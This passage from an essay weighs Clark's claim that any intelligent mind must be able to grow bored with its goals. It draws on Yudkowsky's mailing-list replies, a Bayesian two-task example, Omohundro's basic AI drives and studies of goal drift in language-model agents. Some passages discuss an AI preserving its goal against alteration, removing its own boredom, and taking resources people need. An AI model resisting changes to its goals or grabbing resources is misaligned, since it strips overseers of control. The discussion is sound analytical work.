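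This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 claim that no goal is sacrosanct, not even survival. The two claims are consistent if the hardwired feeling is only a strong push that other motives sometimes outweigh. But if builders can hardwire a concern for survival that boredom doesn't erode, Clark needs to explain why they couldn't do the same with a concern for people.

Yudkowsky replied on 17 February that he saw no trace of Friendly AI concepts in the discussion. He complained that nobody was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals, or an AI's goal system from the things in the world its goals refer to. He thought people were still asking the questions they had asked in 1999.

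Clark also wrote in that thread that an AI's goal hierarchy won't matter unless the AI feels that existing is "intrinsically more desirable" than oblivion. Yudkowsky asked why Clark had included the word "intrinsically". Yudkowsky didn't elaborate, but an AI that wants to help people has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Survival is then a subgoal, which the AI would sacrifice if that helped people more.

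Both replies are about survival, and Yudkowsky has no known reply to the argument from Turing. His other writings on goals and boredom are relevant to that argument, but he did not write them as answers to Clark.

Another member, Zero Powers, asked why a self-aware AI would go on serving its "stupid meat-puppet creators" when it could pursue its own ends. Yudkowsky answered on 19 February that the AI's actual interests would be Friendliness, whatever interests people might expect it to have. If so, the AI has no other desires to turn to. A bored mind, as Clark describes it, would need one, because it drops one goal to take up another.

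The thread also contains an answer to Clark's best evidence, that people break the rules evolution gave them. Yudkowsky observed that evolution "instructed" people to do certain things without "telling us why". Damien Sullivan illustrated this on 20 February by saying that nature gave people desires that used to lead to children, such as the desire for sex, rather than a desire for children itself. A couple who use contraception defeat evolution's purpose while doing what they want. Having children may never have been their goal, so their behaviour doesn't show that people can drop their own top goals.

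### Two tasks and an unchanging goal

Powell had told Clark that, whatever its goals, a mind can notice when it isn't making progress and try something else. A small calculation shows how it can do this.

Suppose an agent's unchangeable top goal is to complete useful tasks, the sooner the better. Each day it can work on one of two tasks, which count equally toward the goal. Task A has a 50% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each day's work has a 10% chance of success. Each day's work on Task B has a 2% chance of success.

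On the first day, A offers half of 10%, or 5%, so the agent starts there. Each failure then counts as evidence that A is hopeless, because a hopeless task fails every day and a solvable one fails on only 90% of days. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability that A is solvable after n failed days is

0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

and the chance of success on the next day is a tenth of that.

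| Failed days on A | Probability that A is solvable | Chance of success next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.00% |
| 7 | 32.4% | 3.24% |
| 13 | 20.3% | 2.03% |
| 14 | 18.6% | 1.86% |

After 14 failures, the agent has lowered its estimate of A below its estimate of B, so it switches to B. Its goal is the same as on the first day.

The agent has not proved that A is hopeless, and it may be wrong. If A is solvable, there is a 23% chance that 14 days of work will fail. So the agent has made the kind of judgement call that Clark credited to boredom, but it did so because B now serves its top goal better. It may return to A after finishing B.

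Making A more valuable delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. If A is worth a thousand times as much as B, the agent keeps working on A for 81 days. If the two are worth the same but the agent starts out 99% sure that A is solvable, it continues for 57 days. An agent that starts out completely certain never switches, because no number of failures can lower a probability of 100%. This agent persists because it cannot revise a belief, and a mind with changeable goals could have such a belief too.

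The agent's decision is easier in the example because it knows the odds. A real agent has to estimate them and will sometimes quit too early or too late, but a fixed top goal does not make its estimates worse.

An agent might also stay with A after the fourteenth day because it had come to want A for its own sake. That would be a fault, but a different one. In April 2001 a list member, John Marlow, joked that the only way to get rid of some problems is to get rid of people. Yudkowsky answered, "Why, look, it's a subgoal stomping on a supergoal." An agent that wanted A for its own sake would have the same defect, and making its top goal changeable would not repair it.

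### A single impossible goal

If B is removed and the agent values only completing A, anything else it could do is worth zero to it. It therefore keeps trying even after 200 failed days, when its chance of success on the next day is about 7 in 100 billion. If A is impossible, the agent works on it forever without changing its goal or achieving anything, so Clark's description is accurate in this case.

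Even this agent would not have to repeat itself. An agent whose only goal was to find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture could spend decades on number theory, then build faster computers, and drop each method when it found a better one. It might look busy and inventive. It might also take resources that people needed, which would make it much more harmful than Clark's space heater.

Whether the search is a malfunction depends on the standard used to judge it. Clark is right that the agent accomplishes nothing, but by its own scoring it makes no mistake, because trying might succeed and stopping gains it nothing. Its designers made a mistake if they wanted a useful machine. People who find the search pointless are counting the time and electricity it uses, which they value and the agent does not.

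Clark could reply that a mind that cannot see when its goal is futile hardly deserves to be called intelligent. But his remedy is for the bored mind to set itself a more realistic goal, and the most realistic goal would be something trivial, such as counting to ten. To avoid that, the mind needs a standard for which goals are worth having. If the standard is permanent, it is the mind's real top goal, and the abandoned goal was a subgoal. If the mind can drop the standard too, nothing ensures that it will move on to anything better. People may well be like this, with several wants and no fixed ranking among them, but Clark gives no good reason to think that every mind must be.

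A Friendly AI would rarely be in this position, because its goal, being good for humanity, can be achieved to different degrees and through many different actions. The risk is greater for all-or-nothing goals that depend on a single result, and designers have reason to avoid those.

### Whether a mind needs boredom

In his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky listed boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities whose loss would deprive the future of most of its value. But he denied that every rational agent needs boredom.

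Any agent has to divide its effort between exploring for better options and exploiting the best one found so far. Yudkowsky suggested that boredom may have evolved to make people explore, and that people now value novelty for its own sake. An ideal agent could explore without boredom. His example was an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would put some resources into looking for better methods and the rest into gathering materials and making paperclips by the best method yet found, "over and over and over again". It would put fewer resources into the search as it found fewer improvements.

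Such an AI repeats itself endlessly but is not stuck, because each repetition produces more of what its goal calls for. The Goldbach search never repeats a step, yet it may never produce anything. Repetition is therefore a poor sign of the failure Clark had in mind.

The essay is also relevant to Clark's claim that an agent must be able to get bored with any goal. Yudkowsky thought people should look for novelty in their daily activities, but should not tire of basic processes such as breathing, or of their highest-level pursuits, such as learning from evidence or caring about sentient minds. He imagined a scientist who grows bored with changing beliefs in response to observation and decides to believe anything posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Boredom at that level would wreck the scientist's mind. By the same reasoning, a Friendly AI could tire of one way of helping people and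 try another without tiring of people's welfare.

Yudkowsky was describing how boredom ought to work. He expected the human emotion to be cruder, with hardwired responses to things like predictability and effort. A commenter on the essay proposed that boredom is a chorus of agents in the brain, each complaining that the current activity hasn't lately served its own goals. This account partly supports Clark, because a mind with only one goal would have no other agents to complain. But it also implies that boredom divides time among goals, which a mind could do with a fixed list of them.

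The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes up the objection that an AI devoted to making tiny titanium cubes would eventually get bored. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* answers that an AI won't feel boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it. This addresses the claim that AIs would happen to share a human feeling, which is weaker than Clark's argument that a mind without something like boredom could not function. The agent with two tasks is a better answer to Clark. The supplement also predicts that an AI will have "its own weird mix of motivations", which is closer to Clark's picture of a neural network, in which many pushes compete, than to a mind with one fixed top goal.

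### Whether the goal would last

An agent that can change its plans may avoid getting stuck but still lose its goal. Eugene Leitl raised this problem in the 2002 thread, asking how an AI that had grown from a seed was supposed to keep serving the interests its makers had encoded in that seed.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the best-known reason for expecting a goal to last in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent that considers changing its utility function will judge the change by its current one. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books, so the present agent has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. He allowed for exceptions. An agent short of memory might discard rarely used parts of its utility function, and an agent whose utility function others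 can read might gain by adding a desire for revenge, which would deter attackers.

The argument also applies to boredom. If an AI could foresee that boredom would one day make it drop its goal, it would have a reason to remove the boredom, or at least to keep it from affecting the goal. People can't edit their emotions like this, but an AI that rewrites its own code might be able to.

Omohundro describes a motive, which doesn't guarantee success. An accident or further training could change the goal without the AI's consent, and Löb's theorem can prevent an AI from proving that a successor's reasoning is sound. As Drexler pointed out, the argument covers only agents that act on a final goal.

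Goertzel had a different doubt, about whether any goal can go with any degree of intelligence. He discussed it in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel said he had always understood intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", whatever the goals. Reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would qualify. He had come to see this as a limitation of the definition, because he felt that some goals are more stupid than others.

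A critical commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* thought Clark believed that nobody could design an intelligent AI with an all-consuming interest in something like pi. The commenter objected that plenty of people are obsessed with pi. The objection isn't decisive, because even the most devoted of them also want food, sleep and company, so their interest is not all-consuming and they are not fixed-goal minds.

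Goertzel's feeling that a goal is stupid doesn't imply that an AI with that goal would share the feeling or act on it. An AI that judged every change by its present goal would have no reason to replace that goal with a more sensible one. His doubt is more plausible as a forecast about the AIs people are likely to build, whose goals and abilities develop together. But Clark's claim was about "any intelligent entity", and in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* Yudkowsky warned against generalising over all possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny sample.

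### Drift and loops in language-model agents

Researchers have measured both kinds of instability in agents built from language models. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told models to pursue one goal in simulated stock trading, then pressured them towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting. Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models mostly resisted such pressure but often drifted when they had to continue the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending-machine business over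 more than 20 million tokens per run. Every model had runs that went wrong, some of them in "meltdown" loops from which the models rarely recovered.

None of these agents is a good stand-in for a fixed-goal mind. Each received its goal as text in its instructions, and its behavior also depended on habits from training and on later text. Training does not supply a fixed goal either. As Drexler points out, its rewards adjust a model's parameters and don't amount to a utility function, so a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play. Drift in these agents is therefore weak evidence about whether a truly unchangeable goal would last. The loops are more awkward for Clark's argument, because the models in the vending-machine test got stuck without an unchangeable goal.
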